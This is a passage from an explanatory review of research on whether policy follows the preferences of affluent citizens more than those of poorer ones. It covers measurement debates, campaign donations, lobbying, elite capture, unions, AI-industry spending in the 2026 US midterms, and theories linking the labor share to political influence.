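| Policy responds more to the other group | 12% | About 10% |
| Ambiguous | 18% | 14% |

Policy followed the rich and moved against the wishes of the poor in 32 percent of the comparisons between the two groups, making this the most common result. This is strange, because the two groups usually have similar opinions. Elkjær and Klitgaard traced it to one choice of method. The estimated probability of this result was 8 percent when researchers put each income group in its own equation and 59 percent when they put several groups in the same equation.

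Scholars disagree about which equation to trust. The combined one is sensitive to small errors, and when groups have similar opinions, it also tends to attribute influence to the group whose opinions are measured most accurately. Polls probably measure poorer people's opinions less accurately, because people who follow politics less give less consistent answers.

Elkjær and Klitgaard lean toward a statistical explanation. They argue that if the combined equation captured real influence, the choice of method should matter less in Europe, where lower-income groups have won more generous welfare states, but it matters just as much there as in the United States. The argument has some force, but it depends on the assumption that European governments respond more equally today, which is disputed. Several studies also reuse the same surveys or design, so the many estimates are less independent than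 they appear.

Polls may also mislead because affluent people could be adopting politicians' views, rather than politicians adopting theirs. People who follow politics know which proposals have a chance and may stop supporting those that don't. Mathisen and colleagues take this possibility seriously but doubt that it explains everything, because they see no reason why affluent people would take cues from some governments and not others.

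### Changes in spending and levels of spending

Mads Elkjær and Torben Iversen argue that the middle class gets its way on redistribution, and that researchers miss this because they study changes in policy. This could happen in a hypothetical country where the middle class wants 20 percent of national income to go to social programs, the rich want 16 percent, and the government always returns spending to 20 percent.

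If spending rises to 22 percent one year, the rich notice, and only 10 percent of them want more. If it falls to 18 percent in another year, 30 percent of them want more. The middle class notices neither change, and 40 percent of its members want more both times. The government cuts spending in the first year and raises it in the second. Its decisions correlate with opinion among the rich but not with opinion in the middle class, even though the middle class gets exactly the level of spending it wants.

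Elkjær and Iversen confirmed with simulations that differences in political knowledge can produce this pattern. They then looked at redistribution and social spending in 21 rich democracies. Short-term changes in spending seemed to follow the preferences of the rich, while long-run levels matched those of the middle class. In a study of Denmark, Elkjær found the familiar bias toward the affluent and concluded that it arose because they were better informed, since they expressed views closer to standard economic policy.

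Other researchers who studied social spending across countries reached the opposite conclusion. According to Elkjær and Klitgaard's review, Larry Bartels found that spending often moved against the wishes of the poor, as did Yvette Peters and Sander Ensink, and Schakel and co-authors concluded that the rich decide how generous welfare policy is.

The focus on levels corrects an oversight, because people live with the pension or the hospital itself, not with last year's change to it. But a match between the level of spending and what the middle class wants is again congruence. Part of the match may come from people growing used to what they have. Mathisen and colleagues suggest that affluent northern Europeans support redistribution because they have adapted to the welfare states that workers' parties and unions built after the Second World War. If the middle class has adapted in the same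 way, its preferences could match a level of spending that an earlier generation won.

### Which problems get a law

A government can also neglect people by ignoring the problems they care about most. *Social status, political priorities and unequal representation* (Traber, Hänni and colleagues, 2026) compares what people in 10 European countries called the most important issues with the subjects of the laws their parliaments passed the following year. The main data cover 14 issues from 2002 to 2016. The surveys no longer asked about income, so the researchers grouped people by occupation.

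People in lower-status jobs more often named unemployment, crime, inflation and immigration as important, while managers and professionals more often named the state of the economy, education, the environment and health. About 5 percent of new laws concerned an issue when the two groups cared about it equally, compared with an estimated 15 percent when it was 20 points more important to high-status people. The pattern was similar under left-wing and right-wing governments.

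The second estimate describes an unusually wide gap, as typical differences were between 5 and 15 points. More importantly, some subjects generate more laws than others. A parliament passes few laws about inflation, which central banks mostly handle, and many about the economy, regardless of who worries about them. Traber and colleagues adjusted for differences between countries and between years but not between issues. Their result held when they left out any single issue, so it does not depend on inflation alone. They also counted laws without checking their direction, so a law that cut unemployment benefits counted the same as one that raised them.

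Like the pooled chapter, the study partly uses a gap between two groups as a variable, so a version of Enns's objection applies. An equation that included both groups gave a familiar result, with more laws on the issues that high-status people prioritized and fewer on the issues that low-status people prioritized.

### Whether the bias grows

This evidence does not show that ordinary people are losing influence. Gilens's main estimates describe an average over two decades. Bartels found that US senators responded most to affluent constituents between 1989 and 1995, but according to Elkjær and Klitgaard, researchers who applied the same approach to other periods got mixed results. Yosef Bhatti and Robert Erikson could not reproduce this unequal responsiveness using new and larger surveys. Their result is better evidence that it is hard to measure than that it has changed over time.

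The best evidence of change comes from northern Europe. Mathisen and colleagues split their data at 1998, when many Social Democratic parties had already moved toward the center and embraced market-friendly policies. Before then, right-wing governments mainly followed the affluent on economic and welfare issues, while left-wing governments responded at least as much to low- and middle-income people. After 1998, left-wing governments no longer differed from right-wing ones in whom they responded to on these issues, and the bias toward the affluent under right-wing governments seemed larger than before. On all other issues, the bias appeared to shrink under the left and grow under the right, but those changes were too uncertain to rely on.

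This finding is the closest evidence of decoupling in the literature, because the people who lost influence had previously had some with at least some governments. The statistical objection also applies less to this finding than to estimates of the bias itself. If a method exaggerates the bias by the same amount in both periods, the error cancels out in the comparison.

But the exaggeration may have changed over time, because it depends on which proposals pollsters ask about, and in the 1990s governments in these countries began to consider cutting programs they had earlier expanded. The data also include Germany only in the later period. With only two periods and four countries, it is hard to tell a lasting decline from one unusual era, and the timing fits a change in party strategy at least as well as a fall in the state's need for workers.

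Schakel, Elsässer and colleagues, in *Are Left-Wing Parties More Equally Responsive to the Public*, a conference paper on the same four countries, asked directly whether the bias had grown since 1980. The later chapter is narrower and examines how the difference between left and right changed. Other studies with long or recent data have different aims. Rosset, Poltier and Pontusson (2025), in *Unevenly Unequal Responsiveness*, study redistribution in Western Europe since 2008 and ask why governments have not redistributed more in response to rising inequality. Research announced in the University of Konstanz's *Political parties ignore existing economic inequality* examines how parties reacted to inequality itself from 1970 to 2020, rather than to the opinions of income groups.

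Persson and Sundell found that the rich had higher congruence than the poor in 92 percent of the years they studied. The gap was therefore persistent, but this figure does not show whether it widened. They tested whether it widened with economic inequality and found no reliable link. Because they compared each country with itself in other years, this is a fair test of whether a country's bias grows as its incomes become more unequal.

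The estimate is imprecise, however. The Gini index, a common measure of inequality, runs from 0, when everyone has the same income, to 1, when one person has all of it. By Persson and Sundell's figures, a substantial rise of 0.05 could plausibly narrow the congruence gap by as much as 1.7 points or widen it by as much as 1.1. The average gap is 3.4 points, so such a rise is unlikely to double it but could increase it by about a third. Their method also removes changes common to all countries, so it would not detect inequality and political bias rising together across the whole of Europe.

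### Strong unions, low inequality and the labor share

Persson and Sundell found no reliable link with union membership, voter turnout or rules on disclosing campaign donations either. The uncertainty is again large. If union membership fell by 20 percentage points, the gap between rich and poor could plausibly do anything from shrink by 1.3 points to grow by 1.7.

Elkjær and Klitgaard expected less unequal responsiveness in countries with stronger unions and more equal incomes than the United States. Instead, studies of other rich democracies were more than twice as likely as American ones to find policy following the rich and moving against the poor, partly because they more often put several income groups in one equation. For the middle and the rich, the two sets of studies had virtually identical results. Elkjær and Klitgaard conclude that unequal responsiveness has some common cause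 across countries, perhaps differences in political knowledge. Schakel had hoped to learn how political institutions change the effect of economic inequality on representation, but reports having "failed to answer" the question.

Yet Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden redistribute far more income than the United States does, partly because their governments choose among different proposals. Mathisen and colleagues note that plans to reduce redistribution are more common and more radical in Gilens's American data. A Swedish government that sides with the affluent on a modest benefit cut still leaves a generous benefit in place, whereas an American one might be deciding whether to have the benefit at all. Two countries with the same pattern of responsiveness can therefore treat their poorer citizens very differently, so responsiveness to proposed changes is a poor guide to how well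 a country's institutions serve its people.

Nobody appears to have tested whether governments become less responsive to ordinary people where the labor share falls, which is the comparison needed to assess the participation argument. Inequality and union membership are imperfect substitutes for the labor share. Rising top salaries can increase inequality without changing the labor share, and the labor share fell even in Scandinavia, where unions remain strong.

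Europe offers the contrast such a test would need, since the labor share has risen in the United Kingdom and fallen in Germany and France. The test would also have to estimate responsiveness to poorer and middle-income people directly, not only the gap between groups. That takes many proposals for each country and period, and Persson and Sundell's dataset, the largest available, has fewer than six per country per year. Researchers would have to combine a decade or more of data to get a usable slope for any one country.

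## How wealth and organized interests influence policy

In both the United States and Europe, governments have been more likely to adopt proposals that the affluent liked more than other people did. Polls cannot show whether this happened because donors and lobbyists persuaded politicians, because politicians already shared the views of the affluent, or because governments feared losing investment. In Enns's checks, only the estimated influence of interest groups stayed fairly stable, which is a good reason to look beyond public opinion.

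### Capture, influence and selection

Elite capture means that a small, well-placed group controls a public decision or program and uses it for its own benefit. Suppose a town has to choose a site for a clinic. A landowner who convinces the council, perhaps correctly, that her site is the cheapest is using ordinary influence. If the council chooses her site because most members live nearby and sincerely think a clinic belongs there, the cause is selection, because the officials come from one part of the population and share its outlook. It would be capture if the landowner's brother ran the planning office and had the town buy her site at twice its value.

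The clinic ends up in the same place each time, so a study of outcomes alone cannot distinguish these cases. But they need different remedies, since a limit on campaign donations would do little about a council whose members all come from the same neighborhood.

### Donations and access

The effect of donations is hard to measure because donors choose whom to give to. An oil company that gives to senators who already favor drilling will seem to have bought their votes. If it gives to undecided senators instead, it may win some votes without the data showing it, since those senators will still vote for drilling less often than firm supporters do. *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016) cites a review that found more than 75 percent of research on campaign money to be inconclusive or contradictory.

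Kalla and Broockman avoided the problem by running an experiment. In the summer of 2013, the liberal organization CREDO Action asked 191 U.S. representatives, all from one party, to meet with local CREDO members about a bill to ban a chemical. All the CREDO members who had agreed to attend were campaign donors. The emails to 64 randomly chosen offices described them as "active political donors," while the emails to the other 127 described them as "concerned constituents." The emails were otherwise the same.

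| Whom the group got to meet | Described as constituents | Described as donors |
|---|---|---|
| The member of Congress | 2.4% | 7.8% |
| The member or the chief of staff | 2.4% | 12.5% |
| Any senior official | 5.5% | 18.8% |
| Anyone at all | 43.3% | 48.4% |

The word "donors" had little effect on whether a group got a meeting but a large effect on whom it met. The exact size of that effect is uncertain because meetings with the most senior people were rare. The fivefold difference in the second row comes from 8 of 64 offices and 3 of 127. It is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.006), though the result for members of Congress alone is less certain (p = 0.07). The emails never claimed that anyone had given to that particular member, so offices may have been thinking of future donations or taken the word as a sign that the group was serious.

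Kalla and Broockman are clear that their experiment, which measured access to meetings, provides little evidence about legislation. Only nine of the legislators signed on to the bill during the study, in the same proportion in both groups, and the bill never came to a vote. *Campaign Contributions and Access to Congressional Offices*, which examines foreign lobbying, explains that although access has little value in itself, groups compete for it because it gives them a chance to influence how legislators draft and amend bills.

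Donors may not get better access to every kind of official. Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez, in *Do political donors have greater access to government officials?*, tested how municipalities in five US states handled public records requests and found no evidence that donors got better treatment. But the law requires cities to answer such requests, while members of Congress can decline any meeting, so the cities had less room for favoritism.

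### Lobbying

Lobbyists sell both their knowledge of an issue and their connections to the people who decide it. *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) separates the two by following lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator. Their revenue fell by about 24 percent when that senator left office. Their knowledge of the issues did not change when the senator left, so clients must have been paying partly for the connection. The drop reflects how much clients valued the connection but does not measure what they got for it.

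In *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector* (2016), Karam Kang studied all the energy bills in one two-year Congress. Kang found that lobbying had only a very small effect on a bill's chance of becoming law, yet earned companies an average return of more than 130 percent. Lobbying can be very profitable without deciding many outcomes because the policies at stake are worth so much. If a tax break is worth $1 billion to a company, raising its chance of passage by 0.2 percentage points is worth $2 million, so spending $800,000 to do so is a good investment. The estimate depends on a model of how companies choose what to spend.

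Frank Baumgartner and colleagues (2009), in *Lobbying and Policy Change*, followed 98 issues in Washington and found that the side with more resources did not reliably win. On most issues, policy did not change for years. One of their explanations is that existing policy already reflects earlier victories by well-funded groups, which now only have to defend it. If so, wealthy interests may have considerable influence that a study of policy changes would miss.

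### Deciding which proposals come up

Organized interests can block a proposal without openly fighting it if they can keep it off the agenda. The classic study is Matthew Crenson's *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971), which compares two neighboring steel cities in Indiana. East Chicago passed a law against air pollution in 1949, but Gary did not until 1962. Gary depended on a single employer, U.S. Steel, which said little about the subject in public. Crenson argues that the company did not need to speak up, because officials guessed how it would react and left the matter alone.

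This account of two cities is plausible, but it gives no effect size, and the cities may have differed in other ways. Researchers can count failed bills but have no record of those that officials decided not to write.

The influence of organized interests is easier to observe when they draft bills. In 2019, reporters at *USA Today*, the *Arizona Republic* and the Center for Public Integrity found at least 10,000 state bills over eight years that legislators had copied almost entirely from model bills, often written by industry groups or advocacy organizations. More than 2,100 became law. *Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?* (Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, 2014) found that state legislators relied more on drafts from a business-backed group when they had less time and staff to develop policy themselves.

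### Politicians' own class

More than half of Americans work in manual, service, clerical or other working-class jobs. Nicholas Carnes (2013) reports in *White-Collar Government* that less than 2 percent of members of Congress came from such jobs. Those who did tended to vote further to the left than their party colleagues on economic questions. A legislature full of lawyers and executives could therefore lean toward the preferences of the better-off even without lobbying.

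Members from working-class jobs may also represent unusual districts, which makes comparisons within Congress unreliable. Close elections are a better test because luck partly decides who wins them. In *Business Owners and Executives as Politicians* (2021), Patricia Kirkland compared US cities where a business executive narrowly won the race for mayor with cities where one narrowly lost. The executives moved money from redistributive programs to infrastructure. In *Business as Usual* (2016), Brian Beach and Daniel Jones used a similar design for California city councils and found that electing a business owner had no effect on city finances. The two results are compatible, since a council member has only one vote among several. They suggest that a politician's background matters most in offices that give one person real discretion.

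Working-class politicians seem to be scarce because few workers run for office, not because voters reject them. When Carnes and Noam Lupu (2016) described hypothetical candidates to people in the United States, Britain and Argentina, respondents were about as willing to vote for a worker as for a professional. In *The Cash Ceiling*, Carnes (2018) attributes the shortage of worker candidates to the cost of campaigning, including months away from paid work, and to party recruiters who look for candidates among people they already know.

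### The need for investment

In *Politics and Markets* (1977), Charles Lindblom argued that business would have a privileged position even without lobbyists or donations. Voters punish governments when jobs disappear, and business owners decide whether to create jobs, so officials try to keep them happy without being asked. This is the participation argument applied to capital instead of labor. If institutions serve whoever they depend on, automation would both weaken workers' influence and strengthen that of the people who own the machines.

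In *Structural Dependence of the State on Capital*, Adam Przeworski and Michael Wallerstein (1988) found that the argument that taxing profits discourages investment holds only in part. Suppose, for example, that the government taxes profits at 40 percent but lets companies deduct whatever they invest. An investment of $100 then costs the owners only $60, because it saves them $40 in tax. If it brings in $110 the next year, they keep $66 after tax, a gain of 10 percent. They would make the same return with no tax at all, so the government can tax them heavily without discouraging investment.

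An expected tax increase, however, discourages investment. If the tax is 20 percent this year and owners expect 40 percent next year, the investment costs them $80 and brings in $66, so they will wait or spend the money on themselves. Investment can therefore fall before a new government has passed any laws, and the government may back down as a result. Przeworski and Wallerstein conclude that governments depend on capital mainly while changes are pending, and that the owners' threat to withhold investment is much weaker once the tax is in place.

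Companies' influence on policy lasts longer when they can go elsewhere. A firm with one very profitable factory to build will still prefer the place with the lowest tax, even if it can deduct the full cost of its investment. In *Evaluating State and Local Business Incentives*, Cailin Slattery and Owen Zidar (2020) found that when US states and cities made special deals to attract a company, they offered an average of $160 million for 1,500 promised jobs, or about $107,000 per job. The companies generally did bring jobs, but Slattery and Zidar found no strong evidence of wider economic growth. Governments may pay this much because they fear losing the investment, though some politicians may simply want credit for a new factory.

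### What the very rich want and do

*Democracy and the Policy Preferences of Wealthy Americans* by Benjamin Page, Larry Bartels and Jason Seawright (2013) surveyed wealthy people around Chicago. Enns compared their answers with the public's. On some economic questions, the two groups differed greatly.

| The government should | Wealthy respondents who agreed | General public |
|---|---|---|
| See to it that everyone who wants work can find a job | 19% | 68% |
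| Keep the minimum wage high enough to lift full-time workers' families out of poverty | 40% | 78% |
| Spend whatever it takes to give all children really good public schools | 35% | 87% |

The survey had only 83 respondents, all from one metropolitan area. Chance alone could move such percentages by about 11 points in either direction, but the gaps are 38 to 52 points. The respondents were also very active in politics; about two thirds had given money in the past year, and nearly half had recently contacted a congressional office. Of those who described the purpose of a contact, a little under half mentioned a fairly narrow economic interest of their own, and the rest had broader concerns. Some of these contacts count as influence and others as capture, though the boundary between the two is unclear.

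Billionaires are even harder to study because they rarely answer surveys. In *Billionaires and Stealth Politics* (2018), Page, Seawright and Matthew Lacombe searched for everything the 100 richest Americans had said in public about policy over ten years. Most had said nothing about taxes or Social Security, although many gave money to politicians or organizations with clear positions on both. Their silence makes it hard for voters to hold anyone responsible and for researchers to estimate how often billionaires get what they want.

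The evidence that political giving has become more concentrated is better. In *Why Hasn't Democracy Slowed Rising Inequality?*, Adam Bonica and colleagues (2013) found that the 0.01 percent of adults who gave the most provided 10 to 15 percent of US campaign contributions in the 1980s and over 40 percent in 2012. Most research on responsiveness doesn't show a trend over time. This study does, but the trend is in spending, and each dollar may buy less influence if the same number of politicians receive more money.

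Some of the richest donors also coordinate. Theda Skocpol and Alexander Hertel-Fernandez (2016), in *The Koch Network and Republican Party Extremism*, describe how the industrialists Charles and David Koch held regular seminars where wealthy conservatives pooled money for think tanks, voter data and a national organization, Americans for Prosperity. By 2015 Americans for Prosperity had about 500 paid staff, many of them former Republican campaign workers. The Democracy Alliance plays a somewhat similar role for wealthy liberals, though it spreads its members' money over many groups.

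Skocpol and Hertel-Fernandez argue that the Koch network pulled the Republican Party toward its own free-market positions. The network had the means, but the party was also moving right for other reasons, and no study has isolated the network's effect. Its influence also had limits, since Republican voters in 2016 nominated Donald Trump, who promised tariffs that the network opposed.

### A case where capture was small

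Economists have measured elite capture more directly in poor countries' welfare programs, because they can check whether a household that received a benefit was poor enough to need it. In *Does Elite Capture Matter?*, Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues (2019) surveyed nearly 4,000 households in 400 Indonesian villages. They asked residents who the local leaders and their relatives were, then compared the leaders' families with others at the same level of consumption.

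Families of formal leaders, who held government posts, were about 5 percentage points more likely than others to get emergency cash payments, 8 points more likely to get free health insurance and 3 points more likely to get subsidized rice. Families of informal leaders, such as teachers and religious figures, were 6 to 7 points less likely to get each benefit. Extra benefits were therefore associated with public office rather than with social standing in general. In an earlier version of the study, Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues (2013) found that the favoritism occurred when officials handed out the benefits, not when they drew up the lists of eligible households.

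The effect on the poor was tiny. Leaders' families made up at most 15 percent of the population and were only 9 percent richer than their neighbors. For health insurance, where capture was greatest, an extra 8 points on top of a typical 42 percent chance gives

0.15 × (0.08 ÷ 0.42) × 0.09 ≈ 0.003

The average recipient was therefore about 0.3 percent better off than without capture. In a fuller calculation, Alatas and colleagues measured each program's benefit as a percentage of what it would have been if the program had reached exactly the poorest households. Ending capture would have added about half a percentage point on average. Collecting better data on who was poor would have added 7 to 17 points, depending on the program.

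They also ran an experiment with a fourth program, which paid cash to very poor families. In some villages only local leaders attended the meeting that chose the recipients, and in others the whole community could come. Leaders' families did no better in either case, perhaps because a village head can't easily pass for one of the poorest villagers.

Capture caused only small losses here, partly because each family could take just one modest benefit and those who took it were almost as poor as everyone else. Insiders in national politics can gain much more. Raymond Fisman's *Estimating the Value of Political Connections* (2001) examined the Indonesian stock market in the last years of President Suharto's rule. Whenever rumors spread that Suharto was ill, shares in companies close to him fell further than others. The size of the drops implied that connections accounted for up to about a quarter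 of the best-connected companies' value. Both studies are credible and concern the same country, so a finding that capture exists, or that it is small, cannot be applied to another level of government without considering how much an insider there can take.

### Unions as a counterweight

Labor unions might reduce any political advantage that organized money gives the better-off. *Labor Union Strength and the Equality of Political Representation* (Flavin 2018) compared the US states and found that policy reflected rich and poor citizens' opinions more equally where more workers belonged to unions. But there are only 50 states, and the heavily unionized ones differ from the rest in their history, industries and parties, any of which could explain the pattern.

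Becher and Stegmueller (2021), in *Reducing unequal representation*, used finer data on the House of Representatives. An earlier version, *Curbing Unequal Representation* (2019), matched the opinions of 223,000 survey respondents to 27 votes in Congress and to union strength in each district. Where unions were relatively strong, legislators were about equally responsive to rich and poor constituents. An increase of one standard deviation in union membership (a typical difference between districts) raised responsiveness to the poor by about 6 to 8 percentage points, according to their working-paper summary.

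Stronger unions and fairer representation could still have a common cause, such as a local tradition of political activism. To address this, Becher and Stegmueller used an instrumental variable, which is something that affects representation only through its effect on union membership. Theirs is based on history and geography. If a district has strong unions today only because of the industry located there generations ago, and its legislators also listen more to the poor, the unions are probably the reason.

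The study's weakest assumption is that old industries affect legislators' responsiveness to poorer voters only through unions. Those industries may also have left behind party loyalties, ethnic organizations or a sense of shared interest that make legislators listen to poorer voters with or without unions. No statistical test can fully rule this out. The study makes a causal effect likely and is much better evidence than a comparison of states, though weaker than an experiment.

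In *From the Bargaining Table to the Ballot Box* (2018), James Feigenbaum, Alexander Hertel-Fernandez and Vanessa Williamson studied right-to-work laws, which weaken unions by letting workers in unionized workplaces avoid paying for representation. They compared neighboring counties on either side of a state border and found that these laws lowered the Democratic share of the presidential vote by 3.5 percentage points and turnout by 2 to 3 points. Fewer people from working-class jobs went on to serve in state legislatures and Congress. This design gives stronger evidence of cause and effect, but it measures elections rather than whose opinions policy follows.

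These results also fit Becher and Stegmueller's finding that unions influence Congress through campaign contributions and by affecting which party wins the seat. Unions therefore use some of the same channels as wealthy donors. The decline in worker power may explain much of the fall in the US labor share, and it could also have made representation less equal. However, Persson and Sundell found no reliable link between union membership and unequal congruence in Europe.

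This result complicates the participation argument because a union can make legislators listen to poorer people without anyone going on strike. Workers' political influence therefore depends on organization as well as on how much the economy needs their work. But members pay their dues out of wages, so if machines took over their jobs, the unions would eventually run out of money for campaigns.

### AI money in the 2026 midterms

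AI companies and their investors became major spenders in the US congressional elections of November 2026. They worked mainly through super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats. The $250 million in White (2026), *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, also includes spending by the cryptocurrency industry, which spent roughly twice as much as AI.

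The AI money came from rival camps. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national set of rules that would override state laws. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes its aim as blocking state AI rules and punishing the lawmakers who push them. Its donors include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stronger safeguards. Its donors include Amodei, who gave $1 million, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). Anthropic has given millions more to a nonprofit associated with Public First, on the condition that the money not go to elections.

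The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a candidate in a Democratic primary in New York City who had co-authored the state's AI safety law. Sledge calculates that they spent $21.3 million for or against Bores, out of $50.7 million on all primaries. Bores lost to a candidate who had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future helped to defeat an opponent without gaining an obvious ally. A contest between two parts of an industry also does not look much like capture by one small group, unless both sides keep proposals that neither would accept off the agenda.

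Leading the Future's side spent more on South Carolina's Senate race than on any other competitive race in the general election. By Stan's count, it spent $4.8 million to support the Republican, Darline Graham, who lost to Annie Andrews. Andrews had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Most other Republicans whom AI groups backed in close races also lost. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, had already concluded in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

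The defeats are weaker evidence than they look because Democrats won control of Congress (Chow, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, 2026). Republicans in close races were already at a disadvantage, and nobody knows how they would have done without the money. A record of victories would have been no more informative. The crypto network Fairshake claims to have backed the winner in 86 of 93 races (White, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, 2026). Its candidates won all 74 races in which they were the favorites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive races.

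Leading the Future spent most of its roughly $10 million for the general election on safe seats, where money cannot change who wins. White thinks that such spending rewards loyalty and improves a network's record. Kalla and Broockman's experiment suggests that legislators may also be more willing to meet a group they know has money to give. The industry could therefore lose the visible races and still gain influence over legislation. The elections show that AI companies cannot simply buy seats in Congress, but not whether they can shape its bills. A better test of that influence would be whether Congress overrides state AI laws that most voters want to keep.

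On the same day, voters decided some questions about the industry directly. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) cites CNBC's count of 41 local measures in 10 states that would restrict the construction of data centers. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that opponents won all but one. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review of industrial projects. Ohio had 21 of the measures, several of which banned data centers outright or above a certain size. Some measures in Illinois and New Jersey were only advisory.

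These votes against data centers are good evidence against capture at the local level. The towns turned down investment and property tax revenue that, on Lindblom's argument, officials would try to attract. But voters made these decisions, not officials. More than half of the measures began as citizen initiatives (Mahoney 2026, *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*), which may mean that local governments would have been more welcoming on their own.

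Measures reach the ballot where people have already organized, so the 41 places are not a random sample. Opposition was wider than that at least in Ohio, where 71 percent of people in an October poll favored a temporary ban on new data centers. Residents also had unusual leverage because a data center needs land and a permit in a particular place. The people who live there can refuse something the company wants even if it has no use for their labor. But this leverage is local. A company that loses one vote can apply in the next county, and Americans cannot vote directly on whether federal law should override their states' rules on AI.

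## Whether a population's economic weight affects its political weight

Residents could reject data centers because they had a vote and the companies needed a local permit. The participation argument is about a broader influence that people supposedly have because the economy and the state need their work and taxes. If the argument is right, a group that contributes less to the economy would lose influence over policy even if it kept the vote. Two established theories of redistribution differ on what happens when workers' incomes fall behind.

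### Opposite predictions about redistribution

In *A Rational Theory of the Size of Government* (1981), Allan Meltzer and Scott Richard imagine a government that taxes everyone's income at the same rate and divides the money equally. Voters choose the rate by majority, so the median voter, the person in the middle of the income distribution, casts the deciding vote. A few people earn a great deal, which pulls average income above the median. The median voter therefore gains from some redistribution, but high taxes discourage work and leave less to share.

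Suppose the average income is 100, and a tax rate of t wastes a fraction t²/2 of all income. That is 2 percent of income at a rate of 20 percent and 8 percent at a rate of 40 percent. The median voter's best rate is then

t = 1 − (median income ÷ average income)

| | Median income of 80 | Median income of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Tax rate the median voter prefers | 20% | 40% |
| Tax the median voter pays | 16 | 24 |
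| Payment everyone receives | 18 | 32 |
| Median voter's final income | 82 | 68 |
| Net loss for someone with an income of 300 | 42 | 88 |

If everyone in this example earns the same wage and a small minority owns all the capital, the median income is the labor share times the average income. A fall in the median income from 80 to 60 then means that the labor share has fallen from 80 to 60 percent. The median voter loses 20 before taxes but only 14 after taxes, because the government redistributes more.

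Meltzer and Richard's theory predicts that a democracy will do more for workers as their share of income falls. But it assumes that a vote counts the same however little the voter earns, which contradicts the participation argument.

Power-resource theory, which the Swedish sociologist Walter Korpi helped develop, makes the opposite prediction. Employers have power because they own capital, and workers can offset it only by organizing in unions and left-wing parties. Redistribution depends on how strong those organizations are. If workers' share of income falls because their organizations have weakened, the theory predicts that the government will redistribute less, even though workers have more to gain from it.

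Iversen and Soskice (2009), in *Distribution & Redistribution*, point out a tension in this theory. Some of its supporters, at times including Korpi, also claim that left-wing governments "compensate" capital for redistribution. If compensation leaves owners no worse off, there is no conflict for workers' power to settle. Iversen and Soskice trace differences between countries to how nineteenth-century economies were organized and the electoral systems that followed. Strong unions and generous welfare states could then share an origin without one causing the other.

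Both theories could also be partly right. Suppose the rich want no redistribution, and the actual tax rate is an average of the rates that they and the median voter want, weighted by influence. At a median income of 80, the median voter wants a rate of 20 percent and, with 80 percent of the influence, gets 16 percent. If the median income falls to 60, the median voter wants 40 percent, but if their influence has also halved to 40 percent, the rate is still 16 percent. Steady social spending is therefore weak evidence that ordinary people have as much influence as before.

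### Government spending when capital earns more

In a joint study close to this question, the economist Francisco Rodríguez found that governments spent less where capital received a larger share of income. The correlation held up with different control variables and without outliers, and tests of causality suggested that capital's share affected spending, not the other way around. A model in which interest groups compete for influence can explain this pattern, while a median-voter model predicts the opposite.

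This supports the idea that economic weight brings political weight, but other explanations are possible. Tests of causality in such data usually check which variable changes first, so if a third factor affects capital's share early and spending late, the tests can wrongly show the share driving spending. National accounting methods can also create part of the correlation. Government services have almost no recorded capital income, so a larger government automatically lowers capital's share in figures for the whole economy.

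Loukas Karabarbounis, whose measures of the labor share appear above, reached a similar conclusion about income groups in *One Dollar, One Vote* (2011). In a panel of rich democracies, when a group's income rose, redistribution moved toward what that group would be expected to want. If the poor became poorer, for example, they got less redistribution, although they needed more. The paper uses income rather than polls to infer what each group wants, so changes in people's actual opinions could explain some of the result.

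These two findings are about policy within a political system, so they bear more directly on responsiveness than most of the literature on inequality and democracy. Neither explains why money would bring influence. Richer groups can donate more and are also more necessary to the economy, but only the second explanation supports the participation argument.

### Democracy can raise workers' share

A correlation between the labor share and political influence could also arise because political influence raises the labor share. In *Democracies Pay Higher Wages*, Rodrik (1999) compared manufacturing wages across countries and over time within them. He controlled for labor productivity, so he was in effect comparing how much of what workers produce goes to them. He found that more democratic countries paid higher wages, and estimated that average wages in a country like Mexico would rise by 10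 to 40 percent if it became as democratic as the United States.

*Do Democracies Pay Higher Wages?* (Alvarez Barreno, 2025), an early draft, reviews the studies that followed. Marta Guerriero estimated that going from complete dictatorship to full democracy would raise the labor share by 14 to 34 percentage points. Erik Bengtsson and co-authors found that capital's share fell in European countries after reforms such as universal suffrage. David Brown, using data on 119 countries from 1950 to 2017, found that workers in democracies received a larger share of income and worked fewer hours.

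The top of Guerriero's range is hard to believe. It is several times larger than the worldwide decline in the labor share since 1980, and it comes from comparing countries that differ in many other ways. Alvarez Barreno instead follows countries before and after they introduced universal suffrage. The labor share showed no clear trend beforehand and was 3 to 6 points higher 10 to 20 years later. This estimate is more plausible, though the reforms include China in 1947 and North Korea in 1948, where a legal right to vote did not give people a real choice.

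Alvarez Barreno thinks that democracy helps workers mainly by letting them organize. Rodrik had found that, of the features in one democracy index, only competition in political participation had a substantial effect on wages. Singapore and Taiwan illustrate the idea. Their average scores for electoral democracy between 1960 and 2019 were almost the same, but Taiwan had a more active civil society and a labor share of 73 percent, compared with 43 percent in Singapore. Rwanda is harder to explain, because it was less democratic than either but had a labor share of 76 percent.

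If political rights raise the labor share, a falling share could result from lost political influence rather than cause it. Workers might first lose favorable labor laws and then lose income. Their declining influence would then have begun in politics, not in falling demand for their work. A researcher who finds the labor share and workers' influence declining together would need to know which fell first.

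### Inequality and the survival of democracy

Most research on economic inequality and politics asks whether a country is or remains a democracy. Influential theories by Carles Boix and by Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson build on Meltzer and Richard's model. In the example above, someone with an income of 300 loses 42 to redistribution when the median income is 80, and 88 when it is 60. Greater inequality therefore gives the poor more reason to demand democracy and the rich more reason to resist it.

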